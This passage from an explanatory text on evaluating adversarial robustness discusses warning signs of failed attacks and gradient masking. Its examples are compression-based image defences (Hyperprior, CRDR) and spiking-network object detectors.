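| Unstable predictions | the loss varies by at least 10% on average within an l2 distance of 0.001 | EOT | irregularities on a larger scale |
| Silent success | an earlier image fooled the model but the last one doesn't | save the best image | an attack that never finds an example |
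| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps gave at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | more steps or a larger step size | an attack stuck in one place |
| Transfer failure | the image fools a substitute model but not the real one | include the whole defence in the attack | an image that fools neither model |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even without a norm budget | another loss | faults that appear only at small budgets |

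Before the attack, the evaluator checks the gradient and the stability of the loss on a few images, because a fault in either would make the full run pointless. The evaluator then uses the finished run to check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If none of these problems appears and the attack still fails, the evaluator repeats it with no limit on the perturbation size.

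Pintor and colleagues include a projection onto the ball and the box in their general description of an attack, but none of the six failures they list concerns it. A pixel stuck outside the range by a clip inside the loss wouldn't raise the first flag if the code computes the gradient for the original image. It wouldn't raise the fourth either, since a stuck attack has stopped improving. Only the unconstrained attack has a good chance of revealing the problem. Pintor and colleagues also warn that raising no flags doesn't prove a defence is robust.

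### Masking in one compression defence but not another

A defence can try to remove an adversarial change by compressing and decompressing the image before classification. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested several compression models on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy for two of them, Hyperprior and CRDR, with a ResNet-50 classifier, an l∞ budget of 4/255 and ten PGD steps. Both are neural networks, and this version of CRDR fills in realistic detail that compression has removed.

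| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 61.7% |
| Ignores the compression | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| True gradient of the whole defence | 78.8% | 35.9% |
| BPDA, derivative set to 1 | 10.9% | 56.4% |
| BPDA, gradient from a substitute network | 1.0% | 47.6% |

Against Hyperprior, the attack that used the true gradient had no effect, while an attack that ignored the compression did considerable damage. One would expect the first attack to be stronger, because it takes the defence into account. The substitute network, which Räber and colleagues had trained to imitate Hyperprior's output, provided a usable gradient, and the attack that used it broke the defence almost completely.

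They confirmed the masking by replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random noise. After 400 steps at 4/255, accuracy was 78.9% with the true gradient and 79.2% with noise, so the gradient gave the attacker practically no information. Other researchers could easily use this control, but it can miss partial masking because a poor gradient may still be better than noise.

For CRDR, the true gradient worked best of the attacks in the table, as expected. Accuracy on 5,000 images at 4/255 also fell with more steps, from 36.1% after ten to 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. At 16/255, it was 1.3% after 400 steps. Räber and colleagues conclude that most of CRDR's resistance is real.

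The evidence supports a weaker version of that conclusion. The gradients clearly contain useful information, but Räber and colleagues found that CRDR's loss surface was much more irregular than the bare classifier's, and that at 16/255 the substitute gradient sometimes worked better than the true one. They describe this as some masking. They also argue that a defence's failure at large budgets makes its accuracy at small ones more likely to be genuine. That inference failed for the Twins ballot network, whose accuracy fell to zero at larger budgets even though its accuracy at 4/255 had been overestimated by 23 points.

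Their attacks on the classifier all used cross-entropy, so a margin loss might lower the figures further. They compare the ten-step result of 35.9% with other defences, but that result is already far above the 19.2% that remained after 400 steps.

The same study found gradient masking in a defence that compresses the image several times in a row. The defence's accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker computed the gradient through fewer rounds of compression than the defence used. Here too, a shorter approximation gave the attacker a more useful gradient than the full computation did.

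### A false alarm

The warning signs of gradient masking can also appear when the gradients are good. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked four object detectors built from spiking neural networks, whose units send pulses instead of continuous values. On one of them, EMS-YOLO, a weak attack did slightly more damage than a strong one. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced the detector's accuracy score by 92.0%, while 100 steps of Auto-PGD reduced it by 89.4%.

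Kang and Baek conclude that the gradients were informative, although this result looks like obfuscated gradients. The attacks minimised the detector's total confidence, which makes detections disappear, rather than the accuracy score. Measured by detections removed, the stronger attack did better than PGD, removing 89% compared with 29%. The number removed also rose steadily with the number of PGD steps, and adversarial examples from other models had little effect.

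The weaker attack left most detections in place but made nearly all of them wrong, which hurt accuracy just as much. A stronger attack is certain to do better only on the loss it optimises, so comparing weak and strong attacks is a reliable test for masking only if the comparison includes that loss as well as the final score.
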